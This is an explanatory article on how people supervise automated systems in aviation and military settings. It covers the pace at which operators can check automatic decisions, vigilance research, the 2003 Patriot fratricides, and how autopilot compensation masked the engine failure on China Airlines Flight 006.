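# Supervising automation at a pace people can follow, and the risk of switching it off under pressure

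## What does supervising an automatic system involve, and what has been claimed about pace?

Supervisory control is the work of directing and watching a machine that mostly runs by itself. A person sets a goal, a computer pursues it by reading sensors and moving controls, and the person corrects the computer or takes over if the result looks wrong. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, and so do operators in power stations, refineries and chemical plants. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the name to an analogy with managing people, in which a manager gives general directions and staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back in summary. The report divides the supervisor's job into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening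 when necessary, and learning from what happened.

To have an autopilot hold an aircraft at 10,000 feet, the pilot enters that altitude. The autopilot repeatedly compares it with the measured altitude and moves the control surfaces to reduce any difference. The pilot doesn't move the controls, but has to keep comparing what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing. *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, similarly describes monitoring as comparing the actual flightpath with the expected one. A difference should trigger corrective action.

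The instruments show the actual flightpath, but the expected one exists only in the pilot's head, as part of a mental picture of the process that takes work to build. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this picture for operators of industrial plants. They keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made about the process, including what they intend to do next, rather than raw readings. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching and suddenly has to act doesn't have that time to prepare.

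A supervisor needs to understand both the process and the automation that controls it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes this point in *Safety-Guided Design*, a chapter of her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She illustrates it with an Airbus A320 accident at Bangalore, in which the pilot misunderstood the automation. During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude, probably without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude entered before. Because the aircraft was so close to that altitude, the selection switched the automation into a mode that idles the engines and controls speed only by pitching the nose. The pilot discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact, which was too late for the idling engines to recover.

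Pace matters because nobody looks at everything all the time. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) uses the term "sampling rate" for how often a pilot looks at and thinks about the important indications. The automation also has a rate, the number of decisions it makes in a given time. The pilot can in principle judge a single decision made between two looks, but if the automation makes fifty, the pilot sees only their combined result and will not notice two bad decisions that cancel out.

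### Two opposite errors

A supervisor misses a fault by failing to act on it in time, whether the fault is in the automation, its sensors or the process it controls. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a famous case, the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. A landing-gear light failed to come on, so the crew put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet to check the bulb. While they were having trouble getting it back into its socket, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. An altitude alert sounded and was audible on the cockpit voice recorder, but the crew never noticed the descent and flew into the ground on a clear night.

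A supervisor can also fail through wrong intervention, which means overriding or disconnecting automation that would have done better if left alone. A situation that calls for intervention can look a lot like one that calls for restraint, as two FAA training examples show. In one, a pilot changes the flight computer's programming and expects a level right turn at constant speed, but the aircraft rolls left, adds power and pitches up. The pilot rightly disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. In the other, the aircraft sinks slightly below its approach path and loses speed, wind-shear warnings go off, and the guidance switches to escape commands. The pilot rightly leaves the equipment alone. Both aircraft depart from the plan, but in the wind shear the warnings and the change of guidance let the pilot see what the equipment is responding to.

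Advising supervisors to be more alert, or more trusting, only exchanges one kind of error for another. A supervisor who steps in at the first oddity will miss few faults but make many wrong interventions, while a more patient one will make few wrong interventions but miss many faults. To reduce both errors at once, the supervisor needs better information about what the automation is doing, or more time to use it.

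There is much more accident data on missed faults. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a US National Transportation Safety Board study of major airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 that the board attributed to crew error. Inadequate monitoring or challenging played a part in 84 percent of them. The Foundation's own figure for approach and landing accidents is 63 percent. These numbers cover pilots' monitoring of each other as well as of machines, and they come only from accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often a supervisor misses a fault on an ordinary day. But they fit a trend that Leveson takes from research by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. In older, simpler cockpits, most pilot errors were wrong actions, which pilots tended to catch quickly because they were watching for the effect of what they had done. In highly automated cockpits, the most common error is failing to act,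 often because the automation did something nobody had asked for or was watching for.

Wrong interventions are harder to count, because nobody sees what the automation would have done had it been left on. None of the accidents that Wiener and Curry describe is a clear case of a crew disconnecting equipment that was working properly. The nearest is a Texas International DC-9 taking off from Denver in 1976. At about 150 knots the stall warning went off falsely, while airspeed and pitch both read normal. The crew had a split second to choose between a near-certain overrun and a take-off in an aircraft that might not fly. They chose to stop, ran off the end of the runway and badly damaged the aircraft. They were obeying an automatic warning rather than overriding one, but the accident shows how much damage a needless action can do at the wrong moment. Some people in aviation already thought this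 way about automatic landings, and held that a pilot who intervened in one could only add error.

### Leveson's three claims

Leveson states the design rule about pace in her chapter, under the heading "Detecting Faults and Failures". If people are to monitor automated decision making, she writes, the computer must decide "in a manner and at a rate that operators can follow". Three more sentences give the consequences of breaking or keeping the rule. They are separate claims about human behaviour, and any one of them could be true while the others were false.

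One claim is that operators who cannot follow an automatic system's decisions will not be able to detect its faults reliably. To find a wrong decision, they must compare it with the right one, which takes both time and an understanding of what the computer was trying to do. A supervisor may therefore be unable to follow a system that makes one decision an hour on criteria nobody can reconstruct, or one that applies an obvious rule a thousand times a second. Automation is legible, as the term is used here, when a supervisor can make out its aims, criteria and actions in the time available.

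A supervisor who loses confidence in the automation may switch it off, perhaps when doing so is hazardous. Leveson's example is a critical point in an automatic landing, in which a system called autoland flies the final approach and touchdown while the pilots monitor it. For this to happen, the supervisor has to lose track of what the automation is doing, lose confidence in it as a result, and switch it off at a moment when manual control is worse.

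Sheridan and Hennessy give some support to the claim that operators who distrust a system will stop using it. They write that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its real merits, and that past some point of distrust the operator will prefer to do the job by hand. They give less support to the claim that people will distrust a system they cannot follow. They argue that greater transparency does not necessarily produce greater trust, and mention a 1982 study in which relative novices handed a task to a computer despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves. Trust is a belief that the automation will do the task well, and reliance is actually leaving the task to it. People who cannot follow a machine may well go on relying on it, in which case poor legibility would lead them to miss faults rather than switch the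 machine off.

The remaining claim is that supervisors are less likely to intervene inappropriately when the displays show them that the automation is making proper corrections, even if a disturbance is causing large control actions. For example, a gust might make an autopilot roll the aircraft sharply close to the ground. A pilot who sees only the roll may take it for a malfunction, but one who can also see that the aircraft's drift is shrinking as it rolls has a reason to wait.

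That claim depends heavily on the word "proper", as another case in the same chapter shows. An operator at a US Air Force installation sent a command to open a relief valve, and two indicator lights came on. The operator took this to mean that the valve was open and left the backup valve shut. But the lights were wired to the command signal, not to the valve, which had stuck, and the system exploded from overpressure. A display that shows only what the automation has ordered could similarly reassure a supervisor even when the correction isn't working.

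Leveson cites no study for any of the three claims, though a page later she gives a source for how many alarms an hour plant operators commonly face. The nearest she comes to evidence about pace is more than twenty pages earlier, where she reports Whitfield and Ord's finding that air traffic controllers had a poorer grasp of the traffic at the high volumes that computers made feasible. That finding is suggestive, but it concerns how many aircraft people had to keep in mind, not how fast a computer was deciding. The rule could still be right, since many good engineering rules come out of practice and never get a controlled trial. But each claim needs its own test, and some need more proof than others, because Leveson says flatly that operators will not detect faults reliably but only that loss of confidence "may" lead to disconnection.

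### Where the rule came from

A strict requirement that people be able to follow automatic decisions would rule out some equipment that works well. Wiener and Curry mention the yaw damper, which prevents Dutch roll, an oscillation in which the aircraft rolls and swings from side to side. The corrections are usually too quick for a human to make, so designers build the damper in and the crew does not regulate it. Nobody expects a pilot to evaluate its individual movements, and it would be odd to slow it down until a pilot could.

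Bainbridge's version of the rule, published 28 years before Leveson's, avoids this problem because it applies only when the human operator must monitor the details of the computer's decision making. In that case, she wrote, the computer has to make those decisions "using methods and criteria, and at a rate, which the operator can follow". An operator doesn't have to monitor a yaw damper's decisions in detail, so the rule doesn't limit how fast the damper should run. Leveson's wording is also conditional, but it applies wherever an operator has to monitor a computer at all, which includes far more systems. Leveson gives no source for the sentence, but she cites Bainbridge elsewhere in the chapter and the phrasing is very similar, so it seems likely that the rule came from Bainbridge and lost its restriction to details.

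The reason changed too. Leveson's concern is that the operator will fail to notice a fault, whereas Bainbridge starts from an operator who has noticed something and does not believe or agree with the computer. That operator needs to trace back through the sequence of decisions to find out how far the agreement goes. Suppose a plant computer cuts the flow of coolant and the operator thinks this is a mistake. If the computer followed steps that the operator would also use, the operator can retrace them and find, say, that the temperature reading is not in dispute but the estimate of how fast the reaction is slowing is. The operator can then check that estimate. If the computer weighed forty variables by a method that no operator uses, the operator cannot locate the disagreement and can only accept or reject the whole decision. Bainbridge's is arguably the better argument for legibility, because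 it covers the wrong intervention as well as the missed fault. An operator who can find the point of disagreement may discover that the computer was right.

She acknowledged that a method people can follow may not be the most efficient one technically, and that computers are usually installed because they decide faster than people, using more variables and more exact criteria. In those cases, she argued, an operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a coarser level whether its decisions look acceptable. Designers will therefore often be unable to meet the condition in her rule without giving up much of what they bought the computer for. Like Leveson, she offered her claim about rate as an argument and cited no experiment for it.

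The paper has been influential all the same. Barry Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), counted 1,800 scholarly works citing it by November 2016, compared with 564 for Wiener and Curry. Strauch, a retired accident investigator, places it in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for fallible operators to be removed from such systems. Bainbridge, building on the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, answered that removing operators from the routine work left them with the hardest part of the job and less practice at it. Most people cite her for that argument, so the citation count is little evidence of whether the sentence on rate is correct.

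Wiener and Curry gave a related rule earlier, in their 1980 guidelines for automating control tasks. Their first guideline is that a system's operation should be easy for the operator to interpret or understand, to help in detecting improper operation and diagnosing malfunctions. It does not mention rate, but it covers Leveson's purpose and something close to Bainbridge's. They added that the guidelines were not specifications, that some of them conflicted, and that they might not be appropriate in some conditions. A few pages before the guideline, they also list what makes an automatic system more "interpretable" as an open research question, so they were recommending a property that nobody yet knew how to build or measure. Bainbridge and Leveson leave the same gap about pace, since neither of their sentences puts a number on the rate that a person can follow.

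## What happens when decisions come faster than a person can check them?

If the automation makes n decisions a minute and a person needs c seconds to check each one, checking them all takes n × c seconds per minute of operation. The supervisor has only 60 seconds to do this, so when n × c exceeds 60, some decisions go unchecked and the share checked is at most roughly 60/(n × c).

Suppose a system makes 12 decisions a minute and each takes 15 seconds to check. A supervisor can check four of them, or a third. If a check catches 90 percent of errors, the supervisor has a 30 percent chance of catching an isolated error. Taking more care would barely help, since even a perfect checker would catch only 33 percent. Making decisions easier to read would help more. If that halved the time per check, the chance of catching the error would double to 60 percent.

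Sometimes the supervisor can't skip any decisions, because a person must approve each one before it takes effect. The same system then builds up a backlog. Twelve decisions arrive each minute and the supervisor clears four, so the queue grows by eight. After ten minutes it holds 80 decisions, or 20 minutes of work, and the next decision will wait that long for approval. That delay might be tolerable for expense claims, but not for an aircraft on final approach.

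These figures leave out other duties, rest, and the time it takes to turn from one decision to the next, so in some ways they overstate how well a supervisor would do. But they also assume that the supervisor picks decisions to check at random, and someone who can spot an odd-looking decision at a glance will do better than 30 percent.

Sampling works much better against a fault that persists. If a sensor sticks, for example, every decision from then on is wrong. Suppose the supervisor always checks the newest decision, and the automation makes three decisions in the time one check takes. If the fault begins with a decision the supervisor picks, three bad decisions will have gone through by the end of the check. If it begins with the next decision, the supervisor won't find it until the next check, and five will have gone through. One check in ten will miss the fault, and each miss lets through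 another three bad decisions.

At 120 decisions a minute, the same supervisor checks one in thirty and has a 3 percent chance of catching an isolated error. The supervisor still finds a persistent fault within about half a minute, but by then the system has carried out between 30 and 59 bad decisions. The higher rate hardly changes how long such a fault lasts, but it multiplies the number of bad decisions made in that time. The harm depends on the kind of decision, since fifty slightly wrong throttle adjustments may do none, while a single wrong missile launch can kill people.

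All this assumes that the supervisor can see the fault in each decision. Repeated checks won't help if the supervisor and the computer read the same stuck sensor, or if the automation compensates for the fault so that the results look normal.

### How often a person has to look

Supervisors often watch instruments instead of individual decisions. In the 1960s, the human-factors researcher John Senders used a theorem from communications engineering to work out how often they would need to look. If a signal contains no frequency higher than W cycles a second, samples taken 2W times a second are enough to reconstruct it completely. A supervisor would therefore need to look at a pointer with a W of 0.48 about once a second, and at one with a W of 0.03 about every 17 seconds. A supervisor who can read the pointer's speed as well as its position would need to look only half as often.

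*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The number of looks per second rose in a nearly straight line with the pointer's bandwidth, W, at a slope of 2.44, slightly steeper than the theory requires. But when five high school students watched six dials, the slope was only 0.61. They looked at the fastest dial about half as often as they should have, and at the slowest about three times as often as they should have.

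The dial bandwidths add up to 1.2 cycles a second on both the four-dial and six-dial panels, so each panel required 2.4 looks a second in total. Extra movement therefore can't explain the difference. Senders thought people forgot where the slow pointers were and looked again, although the two groups also differed in age and training.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and an eye tracker, and got almost the same line. The students pressed the key within half a second of a crossing only about half the time. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31 percent of its crossings, even though they looked at it more often than the theory requires. One likely reason is that the theorem is about reconstructing a signal, for which a later sample is as good as an earlier one, whereas a supervisor has to be looking at about the right moment.

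As Senders himself suspected, people also don't look at dials at regular intervals. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast movement also drew their eyes. Layout mattered too, with the slope falling from 1.00 when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel to 0.44 in the layout that demanded the most eye movement. A designer can therefore improve a person's monitoring by changing the layout, without slowing anything down.

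The theory applies less well to decisions than to pointers. Altitude changes smoothly, so a pilot learns something from each look about the seconds before and after it. That is why a pilot can follow an autopilot's effect on altitude even though it adjusts the controls many times a second. Separate decisions may not have this continuity. A supervisor who sees that a computer has correctly approved one payment learns very little about the next.

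### Whether a faster stream makes people miss more

The 90 percent in the example is unlikely to last a whole shift. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s how well people watch for rare signals, and they usually find that people report fewer of them over time. This vigilance decrement has two main explanations. The watcher may become worse at telling signals from everything else, called a loss of sensitivity, or may want to be surer before reporting one. Speed seems to affect mainly sensitivity.

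*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, describes the best-known experiment on this, Raja Parasuraman's from 1979. People listened to either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. Some heard bursts of noise and had to pick out those that contained a tone. Others heard a tone every time and had to pick out the slightly louder ones, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of a normal one. About one sound in fifteen was a target at either speed, and the listeners rated their confidence after every sound.

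In all four conditions, the listeners reported fewer targets and gave fewer false alarms as the session went on, which suggests that they had become more reluctant to say yes. They lost sensitivity only when the sounds came fast and they had to compare them with a remembered standard. Earlier studies had also found losses of sensitivity only in tasks that required such a comparison and presented at least 24 events a minute.

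Judi See and colleagues later pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, and found that sensitivity fell over time in the great majority, including many slow tasks. The effect of speed depended on the material. When people compared sounds or lights with a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about one standard deviation at 60 events a minute, but when they did the same with letters or numbers, it fell slightly as the rate went up. Reading a computer's decisions off a screen is probably closer to comparing letters and numbers, so these experiments support the rule about pace less strongly than they first appear to.

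Speed may also change how people fail. *Missed signals and the vigilance decrement*, a thesis that compared a fast task with a slow one, found that people in the fast task missed more signals as time passed but answered the rest as quickly as before. In the slow task, they kept catching most signals but took longer and longer to respond. If a supervisor has a deadline, responding too late also means missing the fault. Having more on the screen can also slow responses over time. In the FAA's *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, people who watched a simulated radar display with 16 targets took longer to notice signals as time passed, while those with fewer targets did not.

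Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity really falls. David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many vigilance tasks are so easy that people hardly ever give a false alarm. If people then become more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms can barely fall further, and the standard formulas count this as a loss of sensitivity. Thomson's team asked people to watch for words naming four-legged animals, with some words for other creatures mixed in as lures. When they compared only the responses to the animals and the lures, they found greater caution but no loss of sensitivity. Other researchers objected that Thomson's team had ignored much of the literature. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used a different method in 2021 and found a loss of sensitivity, more caution, and more moments when people failed to respond at all.

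Whichever explanation is right, people catch less as the watch goes on, even when they have time to judge everything, as Parasuraman's listeners did at 30 sounds a minute. This decline adds to the errors a supervisor misses because there isn't time to check every decision. If a supervisor can check only a third of the decisions, and those checks slip from 90 percent reliable to 70 percent over the shift, the share of isolated errors caught falls from 30 percent to 23 percent.

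### When checking takes longer than deciding

Bainbridge mentions a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and then also had to check the computer's. Her source is a talk Ephrath gave at a NATO symposium in Denmark in 1980. She gives no figures and doesn't describe the task, so it's impossible to tell how large the effect was or how widely it applies.

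The mechanism is plausible, though. A computer's answer saves the operator time only if checking it is quicker than working it out. Checking is quicker for a crossword, where a wrong answer usually doesn't fit, but often not for operating decisions, where the only way to tell whether the computer has picked the right valve is to work out which valve to pick. An operator who needs 12 seconds to decide and another 3 to compare the two answers spends 15 seconds instead of 12. If the operator was already busy, the extra 3 seconds must be taken from other tasks.

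Another study by Ephrath, published with Laurence Young in 1981, gives some idea of when aid does help. People did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge concludes that aid is most useful when workload is high. But a busy pilot has little time to check an autopilot, so presumably much of the benefit comes from not having to. Requiring the pilot to verify everything it does could remove that benefit.

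### One minute to decide: Patriot in 2003

A person can also run out of time on a single decision. Thomas Sheridan's scale of automation, in *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), includes a level at which the computer gives the human a limited time to veto an action, then acts. The US Army's Patriot air-defence system works this way in automatic mode, firing unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was much less chance of hitting a friendly aircraft.

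During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar transmitters. The crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, having had about one minute to decide.

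More time would probably have saved the Tornado. The aircraft had just begun its descent, and the inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. Waiting would have brought in new evidence even if the crew hadn't used the time to think harder. By the Ministry's account, the crew also launched the missile themselves, so they may have approved the launch too hastily rather than failed to veto it.

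The inquiry named eight contributory factors, and time pressure isn't one of them. The closest is firing doctrine and training, because the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Another is that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types found around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the types Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. With those codes or a proper data link, a minute might well have been enough.

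The crew were also poorly prepared to doubt what they saw. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators, reports that a series of tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this information never reached operator training. It also quotes the Army's inquiry, which criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew, who it said had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

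These crews had few launch decisions to make. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It thought the largely automatic way of operating was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the system could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate would eventually produce a wrong target. The crews' problem was closer to the one in the vigilance experiments. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

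After the Tornado incident, commanders tried to add a check before each launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But with the batteries in automatic mode, a ready launcher could fire without a further command, and one did. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

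Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. In it, two batteries and the command centre all took the aircraft itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley's account explains more, because the summary doesn't explain how anyone could have mistaken an aircraft for something so much faster. If Hawley's account is right, the safeguard failed because the officer who was supposed to provide the second look either didn't know what mode the batteries were in or forgot.

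The summary adds that each report made the operators at the other posts more confident. Three independent checks that each catch 90 percent of errors would let through one error in a thousand, but if all three fail for the same reason, they let through one in ten. Agreement between the posts was therefore much weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This gave people more control over each launch, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, and luckily they faced no more ballistic missiles.

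## How can an automatic system hide a fault by correcting for it?

The Patriot crews had about a minute to judge an alarming symbol, but a supervisor with much more time can still miss a fault if the automation keeps correcting for it. A thermostat is a harmless example. When someone leaves a window open in winter, the boiler burns more gas and the room stays at 20 degrees, so a person reading the thermometer can't tell that the window is open. The temperature drops only once the boiler is running at full power and still can't keep up.

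In silent compensation, an automatic system offsets a growing fault without alerting its supervisor, so the result still looks normal. Suppose an aircraft engine slowly loses power and the nose starts to swing to one side. The autopilot measures a tiny change in heading or bank (sideways tilt) and moves the control surfaces to remove it. As the pull gets stronger, the autopilot moves the surfaces further, keeping heading and bank close to where they should be. Eventually it can move them no further, and the aircraft begins to roll. A pilot who takes over then has to make a large correction immediately just to keep the wings level.

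An accurate controller hides a fault better than a sloppy one. A sloppy autopilot would let the aircraft wander a little, which might make the pilot curious. If the autopilot holds the aircraft steady, nearly all the evidence is in how far the controls have moved, and pilots don't normally spend much time looking at that.

### A worked example

Suppose a control surface can move 20 degrees from its centre position, and a fault creates a growing pull that the autopilot cancels by moving the surface another half a degree every second. The surface has moved 10 degrees after 20 seconds and reaches its limit after 40. Until then, the flight path looks normal. By 50 seconds, cancelling the pull would take 25 degrees, 5 more than the surface can move, so the pull is taking the aircraft off course.

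A pilot who disconnects the autopilot at 50 seconds may make things much worse. If the surface returns to centre, the full 25 degrees' worth of pull acts on the aircraft, five times as much as a moment earlier. Disconnecting at 10 seconds would have released only 5 degrees' worth. Switching off therefore becomes more dangerous every second, while the pilot sees no sign of a change in the flight path.

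An alert set to go off at half travel would sound at 20 seconds, leaving 20 seconds before the surface reached its limit. If the fault grew twice as fast, the alert would leave only 10. Setting the alert at quarter travel would leave 30 seconds in the original case, but any gust that briefly called for 5 degrees of correction would set it off, and pilots would soon stop taking it seriously. Requiring the surface to stay past the threshold for five seconds would remove many of those false alarms but shorten the warning by five seconds.

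Slowing the autopilot down would not help. Its individual corrections come too quickly for a pilot to follow, but their total, the angle of the surface, changes by only half a degree a second. Anyone could follow that change if they could see it and thought to look. Under Leveson's rule, the problem is entirely the manner of the decisions, not their rate.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs what happened almost second by second from the flight recorder.

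About ten hours into the flight, the aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco. Light turbulence made the airspeed vary, so the automatic throttle system reduced power and then restored it. The outermost engine on the right didn't respond when power was restored. It stayed at low power for about a minute and a half and then flamed out, meaning it stopped burning fuel.

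With one outer engine dead, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. Pilots are supposed to counter this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot couldn't move the rudder. It could only use the surfaces on the wings to roll the aircraft left, up to the equivalent of about 23 degrees on the pilots' control wheel, which turned as the autopilot made its corrections.

| Time from the flame-out | Control wheel | Bank |
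|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds before | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 28 seconds after | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 61 seconds after | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 76 seconds after | near the limit | level |
| 111 seconds after | near the limit | 23° right |
| 128 seconds after, at disconnection | 20° left, returning to centre | 64° right |

The captain knew that the engine had failed, but he didn't know how much of its limited control the autopilot was using to compensate. For the first minute, the attitude indicator, which shows bank and pitch, showed the wings almost level. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. He was watching the falling airspeed, which worried him. The autopilot's correction was making it worse, because holding the wings level without the rudder made the aircraft fly slightly sideways, which added drag. Only the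 control wheel showed the growing imbalance, but his hands weren't on it and it wasn't part of his usual scan of the instruments.

Silent compensation explains only the first part of the accident. After the autopilot had reached its limit and the wings had passed through level, the attitude indicator showed a growing bank to the right for another 52 seconds. The captain didn't see it, although it was directly beside the airspeed indicator. The NTSB gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor and wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. It was two in the morning by the crew's body clocks, but the investigators did not find that fatigue had impaired the captain.

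The captain finally disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster and regain speed, not because he distrusted it. Over the next three or four seconds the wheel returned to centre, removing the only correction the aircraft had. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived, losing more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The crew were in cloud by then and thought their attitude indicators had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft left the cloud and he could see the horizon. The dive had torn off large parts of the tailplane and seriously injured two people.

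The captain was not wrong to disconnect the autopilot, because it could no longer hold the aircraft and would have done no better if left on. But the procedure in his training manual after an engine failure was to trim the rudder until the control wheel was roughly centred, and then disconnect. He disconnected about two minutes after the flame-out without using the rudder. An alert at half of the autopilot's travel would have gone off within 28 seconds of the flame-out, at least 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and at least 100 seconds before he disconnected it.

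The same engine had lost power at high altitude on two other flights that week, and those crews had restarted it lower down and carried on. An autopilot can therefore compensate for a dead engine without serious consequences. On this flight, the hidden imbalance led to a dive only because the crew was absorbed in something else.

Sometimes the disturbance that an automatic system corrects for is the pilot's own input. Valerie Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, lists a 1991 incident in which an Interflug Airbus A310 abandoned a landing at Moscow with the autopilot flying the climb. A pilot pushed the nose down, and the autopilot trimmed it up in response. A change of mode then disconnected the autopilot and left the aircraft badly out of trim. It pitched violently up and down several times before the crew regained control.

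### Norman's argument about feedback

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that the real problem in accidents like Flight 006 was a lack of feedback. He disagreed with the critics who often blamed too much automation for leaving the crew with nothing to do but watch. Norman thought automation had reached an awkward middle stage where it could take over the work in normal conditions, but couldn't handle every abnormal one or keep people informed as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either less capable or more capable.

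He asked readers to imagine a captain who hands the controls either to an autopilot or to a first officer. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot just turns the wheel further. The first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason.

His main example of a near miss comes from a captain's 1987 report to NASA's confidential reporting system. Soon after the aircraft levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer, who managed the fuel, noticed that the level in tank 3 was falling, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him back to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft started to roll, which confirmed that one side was heavier than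 the other. The second officer returned and reported that fuel was pouring out of the wing. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been quietly holding it level.

The wheel was visible to all three of them, but nobody noticed its position until after the second officer mentioned the fuel gauge. Norman later took part in an informal rerun of the incident in a NASA simulator, and the second officer there missed the wheel too, even though he had read the original report. A visible cue may be nearly useless if nothing draws attention to it.

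The contrast with a human colleague is weaker, because it rests on a thought experiment and one of Norman's own cases counts against it. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod while the captain, who may already have been dead of a heart attack, was flying it by hand. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer, but this captain hardly ever answered. In an airline's simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman thought this strengthened his argument, since it showed that people can lose track without any automation. But it also shows that a human colleague may be as uninformative as an autopilot. On Flight 006, the first officer did tell the captain that the aircraft was banking right, but only around the time the autopilot was disconnected. The first officer had been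 on the radio, and since he wasn't flying, he hadn't felt the correction growing.

Norman also wrote that the China Airlines crew had too little time to find the problem once the autopilot reached its limit. The NTSB thought the crew had plenty of time overall, since they lost control more than three minutes after the engine first failed to respond. Better feedback would have helped them use those minutes, but it isn't always enough. The accident report mentions two other airliners whose automatic throttles kept them well above the selected speed on approach. The airspeed indicators plainly showed the excess, but both crews left the automatic throttles engaged, and both aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

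According to Norman, designers leave out this feedback because the automation works well without it. If the task is to build a device that holds the wings level, the designer has finished once the wings stay level. Norman thought it would be easy to write a program to detect one known problem, such as an autopilot turning the wheel further and further. But the next problem would involve another system and look slightly different, and nobody knew how to build something that could recognise all such trends and report them at the right moment. He thought simple alarms with a single threshold were already causing trouble because they were so numerous and unreliable.

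Even a reliable alarm may not help much if it doesn't identify the problem. In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (1968), a study for the FAA, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues had 18 experienced pilots monitor automatic approaches in a Boeing 707-720B simulator. On most approaches, part of the autopilot failed between 450 and 100 feet. Sometimes the failed part slowly moved the controls the wrong way. At other times it stopped responding, which left very little to see, because a dead autopilot looks much like one with nothing to correct.

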